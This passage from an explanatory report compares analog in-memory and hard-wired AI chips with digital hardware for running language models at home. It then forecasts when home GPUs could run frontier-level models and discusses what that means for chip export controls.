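The chip performed 4.2 trillion operations per joule, measured while it repeated a few multiplications in a loop. That is less than half the efficiency of either IBM phase-change chip. Its advantage is density. The flash cells take up only about 0.25 of the 5 square millimetres that the team counts, and the converters, input circuits and controls need far more space. A simpler controller and smaller converters would raise the density without any change to the flash.

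### The Peking University equation solver

A memristor machine from Peking University attracted attention in October 2025 for its projected performance of 1,000 times the speed and 100 times the energy efficiency of leading digital processors. The university says the approach could reach these figures with future improvements. The machine does a different job from running a language model.

In *Precise and scalable analogue matrix equation solving using resistive random-access memory chips*, Zuo, Wang and colleagues (2025) used resistive memory chips to solve matrix equations. A language model multiplies a matrix by an input to get an output, whereas solving a matrix equation means finding the input from the matrix and the output. Engineers solve such equations to separate radio signals that arrive mixed together, for example.

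The solver gets a precise answer from imprecise devices by correcting its own errors. Take the equation 3x = 10, and suppose the analog circuit can only multiply by 0.3 where it should divide by 3:

| Step | Error still to correct | Correction (error × 0.3) | New answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | 10 − 3 × 3 = 1 | 0.3 | 3.3 |
| 3 | 10 − 3 × 3.3 = 0.1 | 0.03 | 3.33 |

Each step adds a correct digit. The method works only if the machine calculates the remaining error accurately, so the solver uses bit slicing, which splits a number among several cells. With three bits per cell, a 12-bit number takes four cells.

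Correction in steps doesn't help a language model, because checking a multiplication requires doing the same multiplication accurately. Bit slicing could help, but it needs more cells and more conversions for every parameter. So although the solver is good evidence that analog hardware can be precise, it is weak evidence that such hardware can run language models efficiently.

### The gap to 27 billion parameters

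This table compares the built chips with the example model. The figures for the flat flash chip from 2022 come from Narayanan and colleagues' comparison, which does not include a figure for its accuracy loss.

| Hardware | Parameters stored | Task | Loss compared with software | Example model is larger by a factor of |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeuRRAM (2022) | 1.6 million | Images, speech commands | about equal to four-bit software | 17,000 |
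| Flat flash chip (2022) | 76 million | Recognising body poses | not given | 350 |
| Five IBM phase-change chips (2023) | 45 million | Transcribing speech | 1.8 points | 600 |
| IBM 64-array chip (2023) | 4.2 million | Images | 0.9 points | 6,400 |
| IBM chip running ALBERT | 7.1 million | Understanding text | 1.8% | 3,800 |
| 3D flash chip (2026) | 24 million | Images | 0.4 to 3.2 points | 1,100 |

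No chip in the table from after 2022 holds as many parameters as the flat flash chip. Progress has been in density and task difficulty. A product could close much of the gap in size by using several larger chips, but nobody has yet shown that a language model stays accurate when it runs across thousands of arrays.

The measured efficiencies give a rough check on the earlier energy estimate of 4.1 millijoules (mJ) for the example model's arrays, converters and partial sums:

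| Hardware | What the figure covers | Trillion operations per joule | Energy per token for 54 billion operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM speech chips | Best whole chip | 12.4 | 4.4 mJ |
| IBM speech chips | System, partly estimated | 6.9 | 7.8 mJ |
| IBM 64-array chip | Arrays and converters | 9.8 | 5.5 mJ |
| Flat flash chip | Arrays and converters | 5.2 | 10 mJ |
| 3D flash chip | Arrays and converters | 4.2 | 13 mJ |

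The 3D flash chip would use 34 mJ in total, including 21 mJ to read an 8,000-token KV cache from ordinary memory. An ordinary computer needs about 710 mJ for the same work, so the energy saving would be about 21-fold, close to the 28-fold saving estimated from theory.

Both figures are optimistic for a home computer. The tests kept the arrays busy, but a machine that generates 20 tokens per second would leave them idle nearly all the time, and idle circuits still draw power. Moving data between chips would also take energy. At this efficiency, the 3D flash chip's errors limit its precision to the equivalent of three-bit parameters, and greater precision would take more energy.

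### Simulations of larger models

Simulations can cover much larger models, because software can add the errors measured on a small chip to billions of parameters. But as Wan and colleagues pointed out, a simulation includes only the errors its designers thought of.

*Analog Foundation Models* (Büchel, Chalas and colleagues, 2025) addresses a basic problem with running a downloaded language model on such a chip. Analog arrays add noise, and their converters restrict the range and precision of the numbers going in and out. As a result, an unmodified model does worse on analog hardware than an ordinary four-bit version does on a digital chip.

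Noise-tolerant training reduces the loss. At each training step, software adds random errors to the parameters and intermediate results and limits unusually large parameters. The model learns parameter values that still work when the hardware changes them slightly. The ALBERT test is the best evidence for this, because the 4.4% improvement was measured on a real chip. For a model with 27 billion parameters, somebody would have to pay for the extra training, and an ordinary user could not do it at home.

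Li (2026) proposes a less demanding way to adapt a model later. The analog parameters stay fixed, while a small set of digital parameters, called a low-rank adapter, corrects for the hardware or adapts the model to a new task. In simulation, the adapters added only 4% per layer compared with a fully analog design. An adapter has so few parameters that it probably can't turn an older model into the equivalent of a newer one.

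Rahman and Qian, in *Attention Under Attack*, found that the calculations that produce queries, keys and values were among the parts of a transformer most sensitive to noise. Some designs would also store the keys and values in analog memory and calculate attention there. In one such design from 2025, the circuit's output isn't proportional to its input, so a model trained in ordinary software does not work on it directly. An adaptation program runs text through an idealised version of the model, measures the results at each layer, and adjusts the scales in the realistic version until the two roughly agree.

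Mixture-of-experts models have a further weakness, because noise changes the router's choices as well as the experts' calculations. In *ROMER*, Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2026) simulated this with noise based on measurements of a real chip, and found that a few experts received far too many tokens while most were idle.

Their method, ROMER, needs no retraining. It overwrites the least-used experts with second copies of the busiest ones and averages the two copies' outputs, which halves the variance of their random errors. It also moves the router's scores closer together, because noise had roughly doubled their variance. These are the results for DeepSeek-MoE-16B, a model with 16 billion parameters:

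| Test | No noise | 25 °C | 25 °C with ROMER | 80 °C | 80 °C with ROMER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harder science questions | 47.1% | 41.5% | 45.0% | 36.8% | 43.2% |
| Easier science questions | 72.5% | 64.2% | 69.4% | 57.5% | 66.9% |
| Everyday physical reasoning | 79.8% | 76.6% | 78.6% | 74.2% | 77.7% |

ROMER recovers more than half of the loss in every row, but the remaining loss is larger than good four-bit quantization usually causes. The results at 80 °C matter for home computers because the graphics chip in the laptop test described earlier reached 70 °C within minutes.

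The paper's abstract gives a much more impressive result, a reduction in perplexity of up to 59.8%, but the large reductions occurred only at 85 °C. Perplexity measures how uncertain a model is about the next token. A value of 15 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely tokens. At 25 °C, noise raised the perplexity of Qwen3-30B-A3B from 14.87 to 15.16 on one set of text, and ROMER lowered it to 14.97, a reduction of about 1%.

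The figures for 85 °C also fit poorly with the rest of the paper. With ROMER, the DeepSeek model has a perplexity of 14.48 at that temperature, but another table lists 18.94 for the same model with no noise. The two tables may use different text. Until that is clear, the question-answering results are a better guide to what the method can do.

Zhou and colleagues argue that mixture-of-experts models suit in-memory chips because idle experts use no energy. Those experts still take up space on the chip. ROMER's second copies also increase power and waiting time by 6% to 12%.

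### Digital chips that keep parameters close

Digital chips can also avoid reading parameters from distant memory, and already do so with billions of parameters. The table gives speeds for Llama 3.1 8B, a Meta model with 8 billion parameters. The first speed is the bandwidth limit for a 4 GB copy of the model, and the last three come from The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1*.

| Hardware | Where the parameters are | Tokens per second for one user |
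|---|---|---|
| RTX 5090 | Separate memory | at most about 450 |
| Groq | Memory on the chip | about 600 |
| Cerebras | Memory on the chip | about 2,000 |
| Taalas HC1 | Wired into the chip | about 17,000 |

#### Memory on the chip

On-chip memory is fast and easy to rewrite, but it takes up a lot of silicon. Cerebras makes a single chip 57 times the size of Nvidia's H100, with 44 GB of on-chip memory. In *Cerebras Inference*, Willison (2024) says he got 1,833 tokens per second from the company's public demonstration, and reports 450 tokens per second for a 70-billion-parameter model.

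Those dimensions give about 0.8 GB of memory for each piece the size of an H100, so the example model's 17 GB would need 22 such pieces, before counting the KV cache. This design is good for a company that can keep the hardware busy with many customers, but it is far too expensive for a PC used by one person.

#### Parameters wired into the chip

AMD agreed in August 2026 to buy the Toronto company Taalas, according to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026). Taalas builds a model's parameters into the chip during manufacturing. Each part of the circuit multiplies by a fixed number, so the chip never fetches that number from memory. To generate 17,000 tokens per second from a 4 GB model, a conventional machine would need to read about 68 TB per second, 38 times the RTX 5090's bandwidth.

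Taalas measured this speed itself, but it also put the chip online for anyone to try. Such a speed would make long reasoning practical. At 17,000 tokens per second, a model could use Qwen's full allowance of 262,144 reasoning tokens in about 15 seconds, compared with 40 minutes at the RTX 5090's limit for the example model.

HC1 can't offer that combination of speed and ability, because Llama 3.1 8B was already 19 months old when the chip appeared in February 2026. heise online's *AI inference cast in silicon* calls the chip a technology demonstrator. Taalas also compressed the model heavily. Willison (2026), in *Taalas serves Llama 3.1 8B at 17,000 tokens/second*, quotes the company as saying it mixed three-bit and six-bit parameters, and says the next generation will use four bits. Small models often lose a lot of accuracy at three bits, so the move to four should help.

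One HC1 chip holds about 100 times as many parameters as the largest analog chip in the comparison. SiliconANGLE reports that the second generation, HC2, is for models of about 20 billion parameters. The example model would need two HC2 chips or four HC1 chips.

The energy claims are harder to assess. Taalas says HC1 generates 73 times as many tokens per second as Nvidia's H200 at a tenth of the power, which would mean 730 times less energy per token. If the H200 was serving only one user, batching would greatly reduce that advantage. In the tests of a similar model on a B200, serving 64 users at once cut the energy per query by a factor of 12. The same saving on the H200 would reduce HC1's advantage to a factor of about 60. The comparison without batching is still the relevant one for somebody alone at home.

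CNX Software's *Taalas HC1 hardwired Llama-3.1 8B AI accelerator* (2026) reports that HC1 costs a twentieth as much to build as the Cerebras chip. Hard-wired chips also need no separate high-speed memory for the model's parameters, a large advantage during a memory shortage.

The drawback is that the chip can never run another model, although its owner can change the length of the context and add low-rank adapters. To support a new model, Taalas changes two of the chip's more than 100 layers and needs about two months to prepare the design. A buyer would then have to replace the chip.

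#### Stacked memory and high-bandwidth flash

Stacking memory on top of the processor keeps the model replaceable and the arithmetic exact. A vertical connection might be 50 micrometres long, instead of the 5 centimetres assumed earlier for the path to main memory. Charging it takes about 5 femtojoules per bit by the wire formula, or 0.7 mJ for all the example model's parameters. Reading the memory cells takes additional energy, and the processor's heat limits how much memory can be stacked on it.

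Since 2022, AMD has sold desktop processors that use this idea on a small scale, with a layer of stacked memory that adds 64 MB. The example model would need about 270 such layers. The layer uses the same bulky kind of on-chip memory as Cerebras's chips, and a stack of ordinary DRAM would hold far more in the same space.

High-bandwidth flash would stack flash chips and read many parts of them at once. Flash costs less per gigabyte than DRAM and keeps its contents without power, so it suits a model's parameters, which the computer reads constantly and seldom changes. Repeated writing wears flash out, so a PC would still need some DRAM for the KV cache, which changes with every token.

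Stacked flash would have to be about 250 times as fast as a good SSD, which reads 7 GB per second, to match the memory of an RTX 5090. A tenth of the card's bandwidth, 179 GB per second, would still be enough for about 10 tokens per second with the example model. The IBM and Micron chip shows that logic bonded directly to flash can work at a small scale, and a digital design could use the same kind of bond without the analog converters.

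### From a laboratory to a shop

A laboratory needs only a few working chips, unlike a manufacturer, which needs nearly all of its chips to work. Ambrogio and colleagues selected wafer pieces with few defects before packaging them. Narayanan and colleagues checked the flash cells, bonds and electrical contacts of their bonded chips and used only the chips that passed.

The example model is so large that defects are unavoidable. If one memristor in a million failed, 54,000 of the model's 54 billion memristors would be faulty. A neural network can probably tolerate that many scattered errors, but one broken wire or converter would disable a whole row or column. Manufacturers handle similar problems in ordinary memory by adding spare parts, which take up more silicon.

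Narayanan's team bonded small logic chips to a memory wafer because this was convenient for a prototype. Bonding whole wafers is a mature process with good yields, but the logic and memory would have to match in size and spacing. A product would therefore need a new layout even if the circuits stayed the same.

Analog chips also use older manufacturing processes than their digital rivals. The Peking solver uses a 40-nanometre process and IBM's chips use a 14-nanometre one, while Taalas's HC1 uses a 6-nanometre one. These numbers no longer give the size of any part, but smaller numbers still mean denser transistors. IBM bought the transistors and lower wiring for its speech chips from an outside factory, then added the phase-change devices at its own research centre in Albany. To mass-produce such chips, a factory would have to offer both steps as one routine process.

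Writing to flash memory takes voltages that could damage modern logic, so Narayanan and colleagues' chip disconnects its logic while storing parameters. They write the cells one at a time, which would be slow for a large model. At a million cells per second, setting 54 billion cells would take 15 hours.

Software could be just as large an obstacle. Programs such as llama.cpp can run a new model on nearly any digital computer once someone adds support for the model's design. An analog chip also needs a version of the model trained to tolerate the chip's noise, a plan for dividing the layers among its arrays, and regular recalibration as its devices drift. Buyers would depend on the manufacturer, or on enthusiasts with a lot of computing power, to prepare each new release.

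New models come out quickly, and Qwen4-35B-A3B overtook the example model after 16 weeks. Taalas's two months would take half that time before the factory made any chips or shops received them. Rewritable analog memory has an advantage here because it can take a new model, even if loading it takes all night. A hard-wired chip makes more sense for a job that stays the same, such as transcribing speech, where an owner may be happy with one good model for years.

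Makers have given few release dates. Narayanan and colleagues list improvements for a future flash chip without saying when a product might follow. AMD (2026) plans to combine Taalas's technology with its Instinct data-centre chips. *AMD купила разработчика ИИ-чипов Taalas* (2026) reports that AMD completed its purchase of Taalas in November for up to $2.9 billion, of which $1.4 billion is conditional. It also reports that AMD has not said which products will use the technology or when they will go on sale.

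## Forecasts of when stronger models will fit

With so few release dates for new chips, forecasts of what home computers will run rest mostly on two existing trends. Models need fewer parameters to reach the same score, and home computers slowly gain memory. Forecasters estimate both rates and multiply them:

Growth in capability that fits = growth in capability per parameter × growth in home memory

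### Capability per parameter

The usual figure for the first rate comes from Xiao, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Densing Law of LLMs*. They trained a series of small reference models and fitted curves that relate a model's size to its test scores. Each model then gets a density:

Capability density = parameters a reference model would need for the same score ÷ actual parameters

MiniCPM-3-4B, with 4 billion parameters, has a density of about 3, so it performs as well as a reference model with about 12 billion. Among 29 open models, the highest density doubled roughly every 3.3 months. The published version of the study covers 51 models released up to April 2025 and gives a doubling time of 3.5 months, according to Tsinghua University's *Sun Maosong's team proposes "Densing Law"*. At that rate, a model released a year later needs an eleventh as many parameters to perform equally well.

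The five benchmarks behind this figure test general knowledge, logic, mathematics and programming. Some developers train on similar questions, which inflates the measured density. Much of the real gain came from longer training. Meta trained the first Llama on 1.4 trillion tokens and Llama 3 on 15 trillion. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that training data per active parameter has grown 3.1-fold a year since 2022. Developers can't sustain that growth indefinitely.

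Factual knowledge doesn't follow the trend. Li (2026), in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes*, asked 201 models up to 1,400 questions about facts ranging from famous to very obscure. A tenfold increase in parameters added about 16 percentage points to a model's score. Among 100 open-weight models of known size, each later month of release added 0.13 points, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, whereas the densing law predicted 1.29. For mixture-of-experts models, the total number of parameters predicted the score better than the active number, so that design makes models faster but doesn't reduce the memory needed to store facts.

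Earlier research cited by Li found that models store about 2 to 3.6 bits of facts per parameter. A parameter stored in five bits can't hold more than five bits of facts, so better training could increase that amount by a factor of 2.5 at most.

### Training efficiency

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 38 benchmarks into one scale and estimates that the computation needed to train a model to a given ability falls about sixfold a year. The estimate depends on how much extra computation improves ability, which was measured on three families of Llama models. The results differed so much between families that the yearly fall could be anywhere from nothing to 50-fold. Tracking the least computation used so far to reach a given score gives a faster fall, 16- to 60-fold a year between 2023 and 2025, but that method counts tuning to benchmarks as progress.

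Training computation grows with parameters times training tokens. If developers split a sixfold annual saving equally between the two, the number of parameters needed would fall 2.4-fold a year, or by half every nine months. The decline is probably faster for home-size models, because developers train them for longer to keep them small.

### Home hardware

Xiao and colleagues multiplied their trend by the growth in computing power per dollar, which doubles about every 2.1 years. This only shortened the doubling time to 88 days. Even that is optimistic for home users, who are usually limited by memory. Nvidia's top gaming card had 24 GB in 2020 and 32 GB in 2025, and at that pace memory would take about ten years to double. The card's bandwidth nearly doubled between 2020 and 2025. Chips' energy efficiency doubles about every two years, which helps phones stay cool but doesn't help a model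 fit in memory.

Memory per dollar has fallen during the shortage. Epoch AI put the price of an RTX 5090 at under $2,500 in August 2025, and the same card now costs at least $6,599. Nearly all the progress in the next few years will therefore have to come from improvements to the models.

### When a 32 GB card might match Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 on the Artificial Analysis index in November 2026, compared with 25 for the best home-size model. Anthropic doesn't publish the model's size. Li uses the obscure facts that the earlier Fable 5 can reproduce to estimate its size at 3.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% range of 1.1 to 11.2 trillion. The projection here assumes that Fable 5.2 is the same size.

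A 32 GB card that keeps 4 GB free for the KV cache and software has room for about 45 billion parameters at the example model's precision. The model would have to shrink 78-fold:

Wait = log₂(3,500 billion ÷ 45 billion) × halving time = 6.3 × halving time

The table counts from November 2026 and compares this formula with other ways of making the estimate:

| Assumption | Wait | Date |
|---|---|---|
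| Home-size models stay 6 to 12 months behind | 6 to 12 months | May to November 2027 |
| Parameters needed halve every 3.5 months | 22 months | September 2028 |
| Scores on version 5.0 of the index keep rising at the recent rate | about 30 months | mid-2029 |
| Small models improve half as fast, halving every 7 months | 44 months | mid-2030 |
| Parameters needed halve every 9 months | about 58 months | late 2031 |
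| Small models stop improving and only memory grows | about 65 years | |

The third row's forecast is the weakest because it extrapolates from two models. Qwen4-35B-A3B scored five points more than the example model after 16 weeks, and a gap of 40 points remains.

Past progress suggests that the densing law predicts too slow a pace. Epoch AI lists GPT-4 at 1.8 trillion parameters, though OpenAI never confirmed a number. Gemma 2 27B, which is 67 times smaller by that figure, passed GPT-4's June 2023 version a year later, in people's votes and on graduate-level science questions. If parameter counts had halved every 3.5 months, as the densing law predicts, that reduction would have taken 21 months. One explanation is that the largest models are not the densest, as Xiao and colleagues found with Llama 3.1 405B, so a smaller model can match them with less improvement in density than the parameter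 counts suggest.

The size of Fable 5.2 is unknown, but Li's range for it moves the September 2028 date by only about six months either way. The same calculation gives April 2028 for Kimi K3, which has a publicly known size of 2.8 trillion parameters and which Tunguz dates to 16 July 2026.

Expensive memory mainly affects who can run the model. If the number of parameters needed for a given capability halves every 3.5 months, an 8 GB card, the most common size among Steam users, could run a model matching Fable 5.2 in mid-2029, nine months after the 32 GB card. If the number halves every nine months instead, the delay would be about two years.

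On tests like those in the older versions of the index, a match seems most likely between late 2027 and late 2028. Matching Fable 5.2 on long unattended projects will probably take until 2029 or later, and matching its memory for facts could take much longer. Li's fitted line puts a 45-billion-parameter model at about 51% on the fact test, compared with 80.5% for Fable 5. Even at the highest monthly gain consistent with Li's data, closing that gap would take over seven years. A model with web search could answer many of the questions much sooner.

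### Published forecasts

In his mid-2026 talk *The Desktop Frontier*, Osman (2026), who runs a company that helps people use local models, predicted that one RTX 5090 would run a model as good as GLM-5.2 within about 18 months, by late 2027. He noted that an RTX 3090 that once ran Llama 2 now runs a 27B model he considers better than Llama 3 405B, and he cited the densing law for the general trend. For GLM-5.2, which has about 750 billion parameters, the law gives 14 months, and Osman called his estimate conservative.

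The example model came within a point of GLM-5.2 on the Artificial Analysis index in August, more than a year earlier than forecast. But the match covers only what the index tests. GLM-5.2 scored 72% on Li's test of facts, while Li's trend line predicts about 47% for a model with 27 billion parameters.

Osman had also predicted in December that a model as good as Claude Opus 4.5 would run on a single RTX PRO 6000, a workstation card. He says one did by March, but he named no benchmark, so this is weak evidence of his accuracy.

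The blogger solresol was more cautious in July 2026. He allowed four to eight months for open-weight models to match the frontier and another 10 to 20 months for that ability to reach a gaming card, a total lag of 14 to 28 months. He expected ordinary frontier models to match Anthropic's restricted Mythos model by the end of 2026, which puts a Mythos-class model on a gaming card in 2028 or early 2029. Office desktops without a graphics card would match Claude Fable 5 in late 2029. His lag is about twice the lag measured on benchmarks, which may be sensible for work that requires a dependable model. He describes himself as terrible at forecasting and usually too conservative.

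In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin measured how long open-weight models of any size took to match each closed model's score, and extrapolated the trend to predict when they would catch up. On the predicted day, open-weight models were still about three months behind by Raschka's calculation. The gap had widened slightly between October 2025 and May 2026, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Extrapolating a lag to zero assumes that nothing keeps the leaders ahead, but they have more computing power and keep improving too.

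### Whether the lag will last

Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* says open models have always been 6 to 18 months behind the best closed ones, and calls the stability of this gap remarkable given how much smaller open developers' budgets are. Osman expects the gap to shrink but not close. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, see open models becoming more useful as well as scoring higher. In their view, nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1 in early 2025, but GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agent tasks behind Anthropic's revenue growth.

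Open models can stay the same number of months behind closed models while the gap in capability grows. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) reports that GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index in June 2026, a level closed models had reached only 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 was already at 60. Interconnects argues that the best closed models keep making more valuable tasks possible, so open models are always catching up. Its *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that one advantage for closed labs is training directly on feedback from their users. It also predicts that open models will spread in repetitive automation, where a model only has to be good enough.

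Large machines would keep some advantages even if a small model matched a large one on every test. A 28 GB model on an RTX 5090 could generate at most 64 tokens per second, and the card would have little memory left for a second conversation. A data centre can run hundreds of copies, try many solutions to a problem and keep the best. Long reasoning also takes more time on a home computer and does little for factual recall. Li tested 30 models with and without reasoning and found that it raised scores by an average of 2.3 points but didn't help with the most obscure questions.

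The value of running many copies of a model depends on the task. A thousand copies might greatly help someone search for security flaws, but they don't help with translating a letter.

### More users and a moving frontier

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, explain why both sides can be right. They distinguish two effects of better efficiency. The access effect is that a given ability becomes cheaper, so more people can have it. For example, training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that the same budget buys more ability, including for those with the largest budgets.

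Suppose a new ability requires a certain level of performance. As efficiency improves, a large company reaches that level first, then a smaller company, and finally an individual. By then, the large company has reached a higher level. Its lead grows if it also increases its spending or keeps its discoveries secret.

Stronger models have less of an advantage on tasks where performance has a ceiling. Programs have recognised handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better one would bring little benefit. In direct competition, such as share trading or a lawsuit, even a tiny advantage can remain valuable.

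Pilz and colleagues' basic model covers people who train their own AI, which almost no home user does. When a company releases a model's parameters, everyone else can skip the cost of training and needs only a computer that can run the model. The access effect can therefore reach home users much faster than falling training costs alone would allow.

### What this means for controls on chips

Some governments restrict exports of advanced chips, and some researchers want official oversight of the largest computing clusters. Pilz and colleagues support oversight because dangerous new abilities will probably appear first in models trained by the largest investors. A few cloud companies own much of the world's AI computing power, so they could check customers' identities and shut down harmful uses. The number of chips someone has also limits how many copies of a model they can run, which still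 matters after others have an equally good model.

Controls on large clusters can also affect home computers indirectly, because frontier-class models are trained on such clusters. Many of the best models for home use come from Chinese companies. Anthropic argues that a shortage of computing power holds Chinese labs back, and that they have stayed close to American labs through loopholes in export rules and by training on American models' outputs. If so, tighter rules would delay the models that people download. Anthropic competes with these labs, so it has a commercial interest in that conclusion.

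The main objection is that such rules stop working once a capable model is small and public. solresol points out that people can smuggle a graphics card in a suitcase and share model files over BitTorrent. Controls on large clusters don't stop a copy that already runs on a gaming PC, and the developer can't recall it.

Fixed thresholds also become less effective over time. A rule might cover training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. If the computation needed to reach a given capability falls sixfold a year, a model that takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train today would take less than 5 × 10²³ in three years, about a two-hundredth of the threshold. A government could lower the threshold, but the rule would then cover many more harmless projects. Some dangerous models may never reach the threshold at all. Pilz and colleagues note that AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of GPT-3's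 training computation, and that similar tools might help someone design a biological weapon.

A recent example from security shows how little time there may be. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model six to seven months behind the best closed models in hacking ability, could turn published Firefox fixes into working attacks before users received the update. It did this for six releases, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

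Thompson argues in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that if only large models have advanced abilities, a few companies or countries will dominate, and protecting their models from theft will become crucial. Small models with the same abilities would give better tools to both poorer countries and cybercriminals.

Chip controls are better at delaying the spread of an ability than at preventing it. Pilz and colleagues expect oversight of large investors to address the worst risks only "for a time". They want companies to test for dangerous abilities and warn governments early, so that defenders can use the delay to repair software or screen orders for synthetic DNA. That plan works best where defence is easier than attack. In biology, a stronger model might not help find a cure for what a weaker one helped to make, and Pilz and colleagues think governments may have to stop such models from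 spreading at all. If a model fits on a gaming card, governments would have to act before anyone releases its parameters.
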